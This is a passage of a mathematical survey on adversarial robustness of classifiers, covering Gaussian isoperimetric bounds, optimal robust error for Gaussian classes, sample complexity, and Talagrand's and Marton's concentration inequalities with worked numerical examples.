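The outside of a ball contains the most extreme inputs, but its median distance from the data is smaller than that of a half-space with the same probability, because the length of a Gaussian vector varies less than a single coordinate does. In high dimension the standard deviation of the length is close to 1/√2, so the 99th percentile is about 2.33/√2 = 1.64 above the median. For n = 3,072 the exact figure is 1.65. A ball around the centre that contains 1% of the data has nearly the same median distance, because the length varies about equally above and below its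 median. Both the length and w·x change by at most 1 when a point moves by 1, and no function with this property spreads Gaussian data more widely than w·x.

The slab |x₁| ≤ 0.0125 also has measure 1%. Half of all points have |x₁| below 0.67, so half are within 0.66 of the slab. Expanding the slab moves two boundaries, both in the region where the data is densest.

Slabs of this kind arise from linear classifiers. Suppose the true label depends on whether x₁ is positive, but the classifier has learned the threshold 0.025 instead of 0. It is wrong exactly when x₁ lies between the two thresholds, which happens for 1% of the data, and the median distance to error is 0.66. A classifier whose boundary passes through the origin at an angle of 1.8° to the true one errs on a thin double wedge, which also has measure 1% and a median distance of 0.66.

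A linear classifier's error set is a half-space when the true label is constant over the distribution, as with noisy copies of a single image, but it need not be one otherwise. When the data contains two true classes, the errors of a nearly correct linear classifier lie along the true boundary. Moving its threshold closer to the true one barely changes the median distance to an error, which approaches 0.67 standard deviations as the error rate goes to zero, while the bound for half-spaces keeps growing. The adversary mostly exploits the fact that half of the data lies within 0.67 standard deviations of the other class.

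The median distance can be arbitrarily small. In the last row of the table, every point is less than 0.05 from an error, and thinner slabs with closer spacing would reduce the distance further.

Fawzi and colleagues give an example in which dimension makes the shape matter even more. They divide the d-dimensional Gaussian space from which their generator draws images into cubes of side 1 and label the cubes alternately, like the squares of a checkerboard. Each label has measure 1/2. From any point, the nearest cube with the other label is across the nearest face, so a point is safe from a change of size η only if every coordinate is more than η from an integer. Fawzi and colleagues deduce that at least a share

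1 − (1 − η)^d

of the points lie within η of a change of label. Their proof counts only one of the two faces in each direction. The fractional part of a standard normal number is almost exactly uniform, so the true share is very close to 1 − (1 − 2η)^d. With d = 100, half of the points are within 0.0035 of a change of label. If a single flat boundary through the origin separated the two labels, the distance would be 0.67, nearly 200 times as large.

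Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier should have flat boundaries in this space and few disconnected regions. For two equally likely labels, the isoperimetric inequality supports this advice, but only for robustness to a change of label. It does not imply that such a classifier is accurate. If the true classes formed a checkerboard, an accurate classifier would have to reproduce that pattern.

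### Unequal variances and other distances

Prescott and colleagues extended the inequality to Gaussian data with any mean θ and any invertible covariance matrix Σ, and to ℓp distance for every p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞. If ν is the distribution of the data, their theorem is

ν(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p).

Here Σ^(1/2) is the square root of Σ, and ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector's ℓp length.

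The proof starts with the case where Σ is the identity matrix. For p ≥ 2, the ℓp length of a vector is at most its ℓ2 length, so the ℓp expansion of E by ε contains the ℓ2 expansion by ε, and the ordinary inequality applies. For a general Σ, the variable u = Σ^(−1/2)(x − θ) is standard Gaussian. Moving u by η in ℓp distance moves x by at most η‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p, so an expansion by ε = η‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p in the original space covers at least as much as an expansion by η in the space of u.

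Prescott and colleagues identify the most robust error sets in two cases. For ℓ2 distance and any covariance Σ, the most robust set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the leading eigenvector of Σ, the direction in which the data varies most. For ℓp distance with p > 2 and identity covariance, it is a half-space that restricts a single coordinate. The shortest way into this half-space is to change only that coordinate, and such a change has the same size in every ℓp distance.

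For p > 2, the distance to a half-space depends strongly on its direction. The ℓp distance from a point x outside the half-space w·x ≤ a is (w·x − a)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞, q = 1. Suppose the half-space has measure 1% and ‖w‖₂ = 1. If it restricts a single coordinate, ‖w‖₁ = 1 and the median distance is 2.33. If w has equal entries in all 3,072 coordinates, ‖w‖₁ is 55.4 and the median distance is 0.042, because the effects of small changes to every coordinate add up.

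For other combinations of Σ and p, Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any set attains their bound, partly because the matrix norm is hard even to approximate. Measuring the movement of u in ℓ2 distance instead of ℓp distance gives a bound that is always attained. Let s_p be the largest ℓp length of Σ^(1/2)v over all vectors v with ℓ2 length 1. Moving u by η in ℓ2 distance moves x by at most ηs_p in ℓp distance, so

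ν(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/s_p).

Some half-space gives equality, by the distance formula above and the duality of norms. For ℓ∞, s_p is the largest standard deviation of any coordinate, and the extremal half-space is defined by a threshold on that coordinate.

The difference is large for correlated data. If 3,072 coordinates each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.5, then ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_∞ is 39.2. At an error rate of 1%, the theorem of Prescott and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 91 on the median ℓ∞ distance, while the true maximum is still 2.33.

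Prescott and colleagues used their extremal cases to design a search for half-spaces that expand slowly in image data, and first tried it on Gaussian samples with 784 independent coordinates. Any set of measure 5% must grow to at least 26% when expanded by 1 in ℓ∞ distance. Their search found a half-space that grew to 26.4%. An earlier method, which searched among sets bounded by boxes, found a set of measure 6% that grew to 90%.

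### Three or more labels

The number of labels makes no difference under the error-region definition, because the adversary aims at a single error set and a half-space remains the best shape for it. Under the prediction-change definition, robustness depends on the regions of all the labels. Fawzi and colleagues' bound for this case is a sum over the labels. It becomes an equality for two labels with linearly separable regions, but no classifier can attain it with three or more labels, contrary to their statement that it is an equality whenever the regions are linearly separable.

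Equality would require every region to be a half-space. Two half-spaces that do not overlap must have parallel boundaries and face away from each other. The space between them is a slab, so a third half-space cannot fit.

For three equally likely labels, the summed bound implies that the share of data within ε of a change of label initially grows at a rate of at least 3I(1/3) = 1.09 per unit of ε. The natural symmetric partition divides a plane through the origin into three sectors of 120° and does not depend on the other coordinates. Its boundary consists of three rays, each with boundary measure 1/(2√(2π)) = 0.20. Points on both sides of each ray are at risk, so the rate is 6 × 0.20 = 1.20, which is 0.11 above the bound. Three regions separated by two parallel planes are less robust, with a rate of 1.45.

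No partition into three equal regions has a lower rate than the sectors. This follows from the Gaussian multi-bubble theorem, which Milman and Neeman proved in two 2018 papers, first for three regions and then for more; *The Structure of Gaussian Minimal Bubbles* (2018) cites both. The theorem covers partitions of Gaussian space into k regions of prescribed measures, in at least k − 1 dimensions. The partition with the smallest total boundary assigns every location to the nearest of k points at equal distances from one another, with the whole pattern shifted to give the regions the right measures.

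For k equal regions, this amounts to labelling x by which of k coordinates is largest. Integration by parts then gives a growth rate of √2 times the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables.

| Equally likely labels | Initial rate in the summed bound | Initial rate for the best partition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 4.58 |

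The ratio between the two rates approaches √2 as the number of labels grows, so the summed bound never understates the initial risk by more than about 41%.

The theorem does not identify the best partition for a fixed positive ε. For a half-space, the boundary form extends to larger distances because expanding a half-space gives another half-space. With three sectors, the points of each that are farther than ε from the other two form a smaller sector. The three smaller sectors no longer fill the space, so the theorem, which is about partitions, cannot be applied to them for the next increase in distance. For the 120° sectors, half of the data lies within 0.49 of a change of label, compared with 0.35 for the three parallel regions. The summed bound allows this distance to be at most 0.54.

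## Two Gaussian classes: the best achievable robust error

So far, the classifier has divided a single Gaussian distribution, and any boundary that splits it evenly passes close to much of the data. If each class has its own Gaussian distribution, the boundary can run through the gap between them. Suppose classes +1 and −1 are equally likely, with means m and −m and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The means are 2‖m‖ apart, where ‖m‖ is the ℓ2 length of m.

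The two distributions overlap, so the position of a point doesn't fully determine its class. An attack therefore succeeds, as in the corrupted-instance definition, if the classifier's label for the moved point differs from the class that the original point came from. The robust error is the share of points for which some change of ℓ2 size at most ε succeeds. For ε below ‖m‖, the lowest robust error that any classifier can have is

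Φ(−(‖m‖ − ε)/σ).

### Derivation

Dobriban and colleagues combine the Gaussian inequality with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. Let a and b be the shares of class +1 and class −1 that a classifier mislabels without an attack.

The lemma limits how small a and b can be together. Among all regions that contain a share a of class +1, the one that contains most of class −1 consists of the points where the density of class −1 is largest relative to that of class +1. The ratio of the densities at x is exp(−2m·x/σ²), so this region is a half-space perpendicular to m. It contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + 2‖m‖/σ) of class −1, and no classifier with the same a can label more of that class correctly. Hence 1 − b is at most this share, which rearranges to

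Φ⁻¹(a) + Φ⁻¹(b) ≥ −2‖m‖/σ.

Now add the attack. The points of class +1 at risk are those within ε of the region labelled −1. By the Gaussian inequality for class +1, their share is at least Φ(A), where A = Φ⁻¹(a) + ε/σ. In the same way, the share of class −1 at risk is at least Φ(B), where B = Φ⁻¹(b) + ε/σ. Adding the two definitions gives

A + B ≥ −2(‖m‖ − ε)/σ.

The robust error is at least the average of Φ(A) and Φ(B). When ε < ‖m‖, this average is smallest at A = B = −(‖m‖ − ε)/σ, which gives the formula Φ(−(‖m‖ − ε)/σ). When ε ≥ ‖m‖, A + B is at least zero, so the average is at least one half and no classifier does better than one that always gives the same label.

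The classifier that labels x by the sign of m·x attains the bound. It divides the space into two half-spaces midway between the means. Along the direction of m, class +1 has mean ‖m‖ and standard deviation σ, and the adversary can lower every point by ε. A point from this class is then on the wrong side of zero with probability Φ(−(‖m‖ − ε)/σ). By symmetry, class −1 has the same error.

### What the inequality rules out

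The table gives the lowest robust error when ‖m‖ = 5σ.

| Largest change ε | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in 10 million |
| σ | 0.003% |
| 2σ | 0.13% |
| 3σ | 2.3% |
| 4σ | 16% |
| 5σ | 50% |

An attack of size 2σ multiplies the error by about 4,700, but the error remains small because it starts so low. The robust error stays at or below 1% for ε up to ‖m‖ − 2.33σ, which is 53% of ‖m‖ when ‖m‖ = 5σ and 88% when ‖m‖ = 20σ. For well-separated Gaussian classes, the inequality therefore rules out robustness only at perturbations comparable to the separation between the classes.

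This agrees with the earlier result that typical Gaussian points lie within a few σ of an error. In the example, the median distance to a mislabelled point is 5σ, the largest possible for an error rate of 3 in 10 million. With n = 3,072, this distance is only 9% of the typical length of the noise, but it is half the distance between the class means.

The separation can also grow with the dimension. If the means differ by the same amount in every coordinate, ‖m‖ grows like √n while the noise in any one direction stays at σ. For example, if they differ by 0.4σ in each of 3,072 coordinates, ‖m‖ is 11.1σ, and the robust error under attacks of size 5σ is below one in a billion. High dimension favours the adversary only if the added coordinates carry little information about the class.

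The result assumes both classes have the same noise. Dobriban and colleagues cite earlier work on classes with different covariance matrices. If the noise of one class almost vanishes in some direction, nearly all of its points can lie close to the boundary of the classifier that is most accurate without an attack.

### The same bound from a fixed attack

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) obtained the same optimum without isoperimetry. Its adversary ignores the classifier and moves every point of class +1 by −z and every point of class −1 by +z, with z = εm/‖m‖. This leaves two Gaussian classes whose means are ‖m‖ − ε from the origin, and every classifier has error at least Φ(−(‖m‖ − ε)/σ) on them.

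The argument works for any covariance Σ that the classes share and for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 1. The adversary picks the allowed shift z that minimises (m − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − z), which makes the shifted classes hardest to tell apart. If the minimum is s², the lowest robust error is Φ(−s), and a half-space attains it.

For ℓ∞ attacks and independent noise, the best shift moves each coordinate of m towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if the coordinate is smaller than ε. The attack therefore makes a pixel useless for classification if its mean differs between the classes by less than 2ε. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an example with σ = 1, ‖m‖ = 6 and ε = 6/√n, where the lowest error without an attack is about 1 in a billion. If all coordinates of m are equal, the attack erases the whole difference between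 the classes and the lowest robust error is 50%. If m has a single non-zero coordinate and n = 3,072, the lowest robust error is about 2 in a billion.

The Gaussian result is a special case of a theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues about any two equally likely classes. If a point of one class is within 2ε of a point of the other, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, and a classifier must then get at least one of them wrong. Let M be the largest share of points that can be paired across the two classes in this way. Every classifier has a robust error of at least M/2, and by the theorem, some classifier attains this bound. Finding M is an optimal-transport problem, the problem of finding the best way to match one distribution to another. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds by the same approach.

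This bound can be positive even when a classifier makes no mistakes without an attack, unlike bounds that start from the error rate. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, three image collections. They used 2,000 images per class and compared the bound with networks trained on attacked images. The networks had higher error than the bound, and the gap widened as ε grew. Training no longer converged when the ℓ2 size of the attack exceeded 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

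Training failed earliest on CIFAR-10, although its bound reached 50% only at a much larger ε than the bounds for the other two datasets. Overlap between the classes therefore doesn't explain that failure. The true minimum error is probably higher than the computed one, because a larger sample would tend to contain closer pairs of images.

### Unequal classes

With equal class sizes, the midway half-space is optimal both with and without an ℓ2 attack. Dobriban and colleagues proved that this is no longer true when the sizes differ. If class +1 has share π and σ = 1, the best boundary crosses the direction of m at

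ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(‖m‖ − ε)).

As ε grows, the boundary moves away from the mean of the larger class. For their example with ‖m‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give the following errors.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack (boundary at 0.69) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best under attack (boundary at 1.39) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always answers −1 | 20% | 20% |

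The classifier that is most accurate on clean data does worse under attack than one that ignores its input. The most robust classifier gets its advantage largely by being less accurate on the rare class, 65% of which it mislabels even without an attack.

No other kind of classifier avoids the trade-off. For any classifier, Dobriban and colleagues construct a half-space perpendicular to m that is at least as good both with and without the attack. Isoperimetry adds to the shift argument by tying the robust error on each class to the ordinary error on the same class. The result applies even to deep networks with unlimited training data.

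The fixed shift gives the optimum even when the classes are unequal, a case they were unsure transport methods could handle. On the shifted classes, the most accurate classifier is a half-space, and its error there equals its robust error on the original classes. The same reasoning works for ℓ∞ attacks. For those attacks, their theorem on unequal classes compares only linear classifiers unless m has a single non-zero coordinate.

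### Three classes

When three class means lie on a line, the most accurate classifier without an attack usually assigns the middle class a slab between two parallel planes. If the slab is thinner than 2ε, an attack of size ε can push any point in it out through one of the planes. Dobriban and colleagues showed that the best classifier of this form under attack either makes the slab thicker than 2ε or never predicts the middle class.

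A small change in class sizes can therefore move the boundaries a long way. For example, with means at −1, 0 and 1, σ = 1, ε = 0.4 and outer classes of equal size, the formulas give a classifier that doesn't predict the middle class at all until that class makes up about 42% of the data. At that point, the best slab for the middle class jumps from empty to the whole interval between −2.3 and 2.3.

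It is still a conjecture that no classifier of another shape does better. The two-class proof bounds the risk from each side separately, but the middle class is at risk from both sides, and the two risks can overlap. Dobriban and colleagues found an irregular classifier whose robust errors no slab can match on all three classes at once. Its total robust error is 71%, compared with 50% for the best slab, so it doesn't refute the conjecture. They proved the conjecture when the middle class is rare enough. For any class sizes, they proved it among classifiers that either ignore the middle class or keep the outer regions more than 2ε apart. When the class means don't lie on a line, they expect other shapes to do better.

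### Learning a robust classifier from examples

The optimal half-space depends on m, which a learner has to estimate. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied ℓ∞ attacks on two classes in dimension n, with ‖m‖ = √n and σ up to a constant times n^(1/4). One labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a vector w, and classifies new points by the sign of w·x.

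This classifier is fragile because w is mostly noise. For a new point of class +1, w·x is about n on average. An ℓ∞ attack can change this value by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Each entry contains noise of size about n^(1/4), so the sum is of order n^(5/4), and the attack succeeds once ε is well above n^(−1/4). Averaging N examples divides the noise by √N, so the learner needs N of order ε²√n to resist the attack.

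Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. When N is below a constant times ε²√n/log n, every learner has an expected robust error close to 50%, even though a robust classifier exists for ε up to 1/4. Bhagoji and colleagues later removed the log n gap by computing the exact minimum error for each N, assuming that m is drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

For n = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, ε²√n is only 3.5, so without knowing the theorem's constants we can infer little about how many images a real classifier needs. The theorem is consistent with what Schmidt and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 in 2018, where a network fitted its training images even under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many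 more examples to be robust, but first rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1.

Dan and colleagues found the rate for larger samples, with any shared covariance and any ℓp attack. Their method estimates the mean and covariance, finds the worst shift for those estimates, and uses the half-space that is optimal for the shifted classes. If the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−s), the method exceeds it by an amount of order

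s e^(−s²/2) n/N,

and no method can improve on this beyond lower-order factors in s. For ‖m‖ = 5σ, an ℓ2 attack of size 2σ lowers s from 5 to 3. This multiplies the excess by about 1,800, while the lowest possible error rises by a factor of 4,700. Relative to the best achievable error, learning is no harder under attack. This doesn't contradict the result of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns samples much smaller than the dimension.

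These methods all rely on each class being Gaussian. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) assumes only that the inputs as a whole follow a standard normal distribution, and allows arbitrary labels. Its learner competes with every classifier that has at most a fraction Kr of the data within distance r of its decision boundary, for every r. Half-spaces and balls satisfy this condition with a constant K, intersections of k half-spaces with K of order √(log k), and convex sets with K of order n^(1/4). If a classifier's two labels are equally likely, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that K is at least about 0.8.

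Let opt be the lowest error rate among these classifiers. For a chosen η and ε, the algorithm finds a classifier with an error of at most opt + η and at most a constant times Kε of the data within ε of its boundary. Its running time is

n^Õ(K²/η² + K⁴ε²/η⁴),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier method, which fits a polynomial to the labels and thresholds it, was similarly accurate, but the polynomial could cross the threshold so often that a large share of the data lay near a boundary.

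Lange and colleagues add a coordinate t to the polynomial to represent distance from the boundary. They require the polynomial Q(x, t) to increase with t at least as fast as it can change with x. Moving from (x, ε) to (y, 0), for any y within ε of x, therefore cannot increase Q, and moving from (x, −ε) to (y, 0) cannot decrease it. So Q(x, −ε) and Q(x, ε) bound the polynomial's values throughout the ball around x, which would otherwise be intractable to compute. The algorithm keeps the average gap between these bounds small and picks thresholds at random, so a threshold rarely falls between them and the label rarely changes within the ball. It enforces the requirement on Q only approximately and smooths the polynomial with Gaussian noise to control the violations. According to the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, proposed the extra coordinate.

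The running time is far from practical. With K = 1, η = 0.1 and ε no larger than 0.1, the exponent is about 100 before constants and logarithms, and 3,072¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁴⁹. A lower bound suggests the dependence on K and η cannot improve much, at least for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages. The guarantee is also useful only when ε is well below 1/K, since at larger ε it allows all of the data to lie near the boundary.

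## Talagrand's inequalities for data with independent coordinates

The results so far require normally distributed coordinates. Pixel values are not normal, because they lie between 0 and 1, and in MNIST most are near one end of that range. In the 1990s Michel Talagrand proved three inequalities for data whose coordinates are independent but need not be normal. His ℓ0 bound covers every product measure and every error set, but it measures distance only by the number of changed coordinates. His convex-distance inequality limits the ℓ2 distance to an error with no dependence on n, provided that the coordinates are bounded and the error set is convex. His transportation-cost inequality does the same for error sets of every shape, but only some distributions satisfy it.

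### Counting changed coordinates

Let P be a product measure on n coordinates and A a set of measure α. Write d₀(x, A) for the smallest number of coordinates of x that an adversary must change to reach A. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved that

P(d₀(x, A) ≥ k) ≤ exp(−k²/n)/α.

The coordinates can take values in any space and can have different distributions. From most points, changing some multiple of √n coordinates is enough to reach A, whatever the shape of A.

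The proof bounds the mean of e^(t·d₀) for t > 0, adding one coordinate at a time. Let a(t) = 1/2 + (e^t + e^(−t))/4. The claim is that

E e^(t·d₀(x, A)) ≤ a(t)ⁿ/α.

Suppose that this holds for n coordinates, and add another with value ω. Let the slice A(ω) be the set of all x for which (x, ω) lies in A, and let B be the union of the slices. There are two routes from (x, ω) into A. We can keep ω and move x into A(ω), or we can spend one change on ω and move x into the larger set B. By the induction hypothesis, the mean over x is at most

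a(t)ⁿ min(1/P(A(ω)), e^t/P(B)).

Now put g(ω) = P(A(ω))/P(B). This lies between 0 and 1, and its mean over ω is P(A)/P(B). The induction step therefore follows from an inequality about a single coordinate:

E min(e^t, 1/g) × E g ≤ a(t).

Raising any value of g below e^(−t) to e^(−t) leaves the first mean unchanged and can only increase the second, so we can assume g ≥ e^(−t). Since 1/g is a convex function of g, for a given E g the mean of 1/g is largest when g takes only the values e^(−t) and 1. If g equals e^(−t) with probability u, the product is 1 + u(1 − u)(e^t + e^(−t) − 2). This is largest at u = 1/2, where it equals a(t). The base case of the induction, n = 1, is the same inequality with g equal to 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

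By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative variable is at least c > 0 is at most its mean divided by c. Since a(t) ≤ e^(t²/4), the probability that d₀ is at least k is at most e^(−tk + nt²/4)/α. Setting t = 2k/n gives the ℓ0 bound.

Shafahi and colleagues repeat this proof for the cube with a refinement that is also Talagrand's. They put a power of 1/α on the right-hand side and optimise over the exponent, which gives

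P(d₀(x, A) ≥ k) ≤ exp(−(2/n)(k − √(n ln(1/α)/2))²)

for k ≥ √(n ln(1/α)/2). With n = 3,072 and an error set of measure 1%, the square root is 84.1. A further 32.6 changes bring the bound down to one half, so about 117 changed coordinates, or 3.8% of the total, reach an error from half of all points. The simpler form gives 128. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 49 times as large but the number of changes is only 7 times as large, about 817 or 0.5% of the total.

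These coordinates are colour values, three per pixel. If the values within a pixel depend on one another but different pixels are independent, we can treat each pixel as one coordinate. The bound for a CIFAR-10 image is then about 67 of its 1,024 pixels.

No bound of this kind can be lower than 65 coordinates when n = 3,072. Let each coordinate be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The points with at most 1,471 ones form a set of measure 1%. A typical point has 1,536 ones, so reaching this set takes 65 flips. The example also works for the uniform distribution on the cube if we count coordinates above 1/2 instead of ones.

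Shafahi and colleagues use the ℓ0 bound for attacks that alter few pixels. If the points of class c are uniform on the cube, and the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube, then at least 1 − 2exp(−k²/n) of these points are already mislabelled or can be made so by changing at most k coordinates. For k = 128 this bound is 99%. For other classes they multiply the subtracted term by the density bound U_c. When the class has independent coordinates, we can avoid that factor by applying Talagrand's inequality to the class distribution. But the set we expand then has measure equal to the classifier's error rate on the class, which may be far below one half.

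On the cube, no coordinate can move by more than 1, so 117 changes move a point an ℓ2 distance of at most √117 ≈ 10.8. This bound grows like n^(1/4), whereas the Gaussian distance doesn't grow with n.

### The convex distance

The ℓ0 bound charges the same price for every change. Talagrand's proof also works when a change to coordinate i costs wᵢ, with the sum of the wᵢ² in place of n. If that sum is 1, most points can therefore reach A at a cost that does not depend on n. The convex distance is the cost under the least favourable prices for the point in question:

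d_c(x, A) = sup over w of min over y in A of Σ wᵢ, summed over the i with xᵢ ≠ yᵢ,

where w ranges over all non-negative vectors of ℓ2 length 1. The adversary can pick a different target y for each w. Talagrand proved that

P(d_c(x, A) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/4)/α.

For any single weight vector w, this would follow from the weighted ℓ0 bound. The theorem is much stronger because one small exceptional set works for all weight vectors at once. With equal weights wᵢ = 1/√n, it gives the ℓ0 bound with k²/(4n) in the exponent instead of k²/n, a loss of only a factor of 4.

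The distance d_c(x, A) has an equivalent definition without coordinate weights. Each y in A gives a vector with a 1 in every coordinate where y differs from x and a 0 elsewhere, and d_c(x, A) is the ℓ2 length of the shortest weighted average of these vectors.

Averages also explain how n drops out of the proof, which again adds one coordinate at a time. Instead of choosing between the two routes into A, we give weight λ to keeping ω and weight 1 − λ to changing it. Since squaring is convex,

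d_c²((x, ω), A) ≤ (1 − λ)² + λ d_c²(x, A(ω)) + (1 − λ) d_c²(x, B).

A small weight on changing ω now adds only its square to the bound on d_c². Talagrand picks λ for each ω according to g(ω) and uses Hölder's inequality to show that the mean of exp(d_c²/4) over x is at most (2 − g(ω))/P(B). Averaging over ω gives the bound q(2 − q)/P(A), where q = P(A)/P(B). This is at most 1/P(A), because q(2 − q) never exceeds 1, and Markov's inequality completes the proof.

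Now suppose that all coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and that A is convex. Take the shortest average in the second definition, and let z be the average of the corresponding points y with the same weights. By convexity, z lies in A. No coordinate of y can differ from that of x by more than 1, so |xᵢ − zᵢ| is at most the total weight of the points y that differ from x in coordinate i. That total is the i-th entry of the shortest average. The ℓ2 distance from x to z is therefore at most d_c(x, A), and the share of points farther than ε from A is at most

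exp(−ε²/4)/α.

In any number of dimensions, if a convex error set has measure 1%, half of all points are within 4.60 of an error. Talagrand's version with an optimised power of 1/α lowers this distance to 4.21.

Probabilists mostly use the result for functions. *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) traces the result to a question about the length of a sum of fixed vectors with random signs, which is a convex function of the signs. For any convex function F with Lipschitz constant 1 and median M, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Consequences of Talagrand's convex-hull distance inequality* apply the theorem to the convex sets F ≤ M and F ≤ M − r. They conclude that F exceeds M by r or more with probability at most 2exp(−r²/4), and the same bound holds for F falling below M by r or more.

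Convexity is a severe restriction for classifiers. A linear classifier's errors on one of two classes form a half-space, which is convex, but a neural network's errors can have any shape.

### Why convexity matters

*Notes on Talagrand's inequalities* (Cook, 2012) has a section on why the theorem needs convexity. Fair coin flips show the reason. Let A be the set of points with at most n/2 ones, which has measure at least one half. Moving a point with n/2 + j ones into A requires changing j coordinates by 1 each, so its ℓ2 distance from A is √j. The number of ones has standard deviation √n/2, so for points outside A, j is typically of order √n and the distance is of order n^(1/4). About 2% of all points have j > √n and therefore lie farther than n^(1/4) from A, a distance of 7.4 for n = 3,072 and 19.7 for n = 150,528. The n^(1/4) rate that follows from the ℓ0 bound is therefore correct for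 general sets.

Filling A in to make it convex gives the part of the cube where the coordinates sum to at most n/2. An adversary can then lower all the ones slightly instead of flipping a few of them. Removing an excess of √n this way moves the point an ℓ2 distance of less than 1.42 for every n.

For black-and-white images, the two cases correspond to different classifiers. Grey images have probability zero, so the error rate does not constrain how a classifier labels them. A linear classifier that thresholds the sum of the pixels also misclassifies nearby grey images, and changes of size 1.4 defeat it. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white forces the adversary to move individual pixels halfway to the opposite color. For the same points, this requires a change of size 3.7 when n = 3,072, and a larger one as n grows.

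Adding a little noise does not restore the dimension-free bound. If each coordinate is uniform within 0.01 of either 0 or 1, the data has a density, but moving a coordinate from one interval to the other still changes it by at least 0.98.

### The transportation-cost inequality

A condition on the distribution can take the place of convexity. For distributions μ and ν, let W₂(ν, μ) be the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn ν into μ. The relative entropy KL(ν‖μ) is the mean under ν of the logarithm of the density of ν relative to μ. The distribution μ satisfies the transportation-cost inequality T₂(σ²) if

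W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν‖μ)) for every ν.

In 1996 Talagrand proved this inequality for normal distributions with standard deviation σ. If ν is the same normal distribution shifted by m, then W₂ is |m| and KL is m²/(2σ²), so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

Katalin Marton found a short way to get from such inequalities to expansions. Let A have positive measure, and let C be the set of points farther than ε from A. Write μ_A and μ_C for μ restricted to each set and rescaled to total probability 1. The density of μ_A relative to μ is 1/μ(A) on A, so KL(μ_A‖μ) = ln(1/μ(A)), and the same holds for C. Turning μ_A into μ_C means moving every point by at least ε. By the triangle inequality,

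ε ≤ W₂(μ_A, μ) + W₂(μ, μ_C) ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/μ(A))) + σ√(2 ln(1/μ(C))).

Solving for μ(C) gives

μ(A_ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/μ(A))))²/(2σ²))

whenever ε is at least σ√(2 ln(1/μ(A))).

If independent coordinates each satisfy T₂(σ²), so does their joint distribution, with the same σ. For two coordinates with distributions μ₁ and μ₂, any joint distribution ν can be moved to μ₁ × μ₂ in two steps. The first step moves the first coordinate from its distribution under ν to μ₁. The second step moves the conditional distribution of the second coordinate, given the original value of the first, to μ₂. Squared ℓ2 distances add over coordinates, so the total mean squared distance is the sum over the two steps. By the chain rule, the relative entropy of ν with respect to μ₁ × μ₂ is also the sum of the relative entropies for the two steps. Because each coordinate satisfies T₂(σ²), each step can be done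 with a mean squared distance of at most 2σ² times its relative entropy, so the same bound holds for the totals. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number n of coordinates.

The √n in the ℓ0 bound appears when we count changed coordinates instead of measuring squared distances. By Pinsker's inequality, which holds for every distribution, we can turn ν into μ by changing a point with probability at most √(KL/2). Over n coordinates, the expected number of changes is at most a sum of n such square roots, and this sum is at most √(n·KL/2), where KL is now the total over all coordinates. Marton's argument, with this bound in place of T₂, gives exactly the sharper ℓ0 bound.

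### Dohmatob's theorem

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared in 2019 as *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, assumes that the data of each class satisfies T₂(σ²), with a σ that may differ between classes. The coordinates need not be independent. If a classifier mislabels a share e of a class, the theorem puts the critical size of an attack at

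ε₀ = σ√(2 ln(1/e)).

For ε ≥ ε₀, the classifier's accuracy on the class under attack is at most exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)). The proof applies Marton's argument to the set A of inputs that receive any label other than the correct one for the class.

At an error rate of 1%, ε₀ is 3.03σ, while the exact Gaussian bound on the median distance to error is 2.33σ. Dohmatob treats the two expressions as approximately equal, but ε₀ is only the distance at which the theorem's guarantee starts. The exponential equals 1 there, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the original errors. The distance must reach 4.21σ before the theorem guarantees that half of the points are at risk. For a Gaussian class, the isoperimetric inequality puts at least 76% of points at risk at 3.03σ and at least 97% at 4.21σ.

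| Share of points at risk (1% error) | Dohmatob's bound | Exact Gaussian bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.21σ | 2.33σ |
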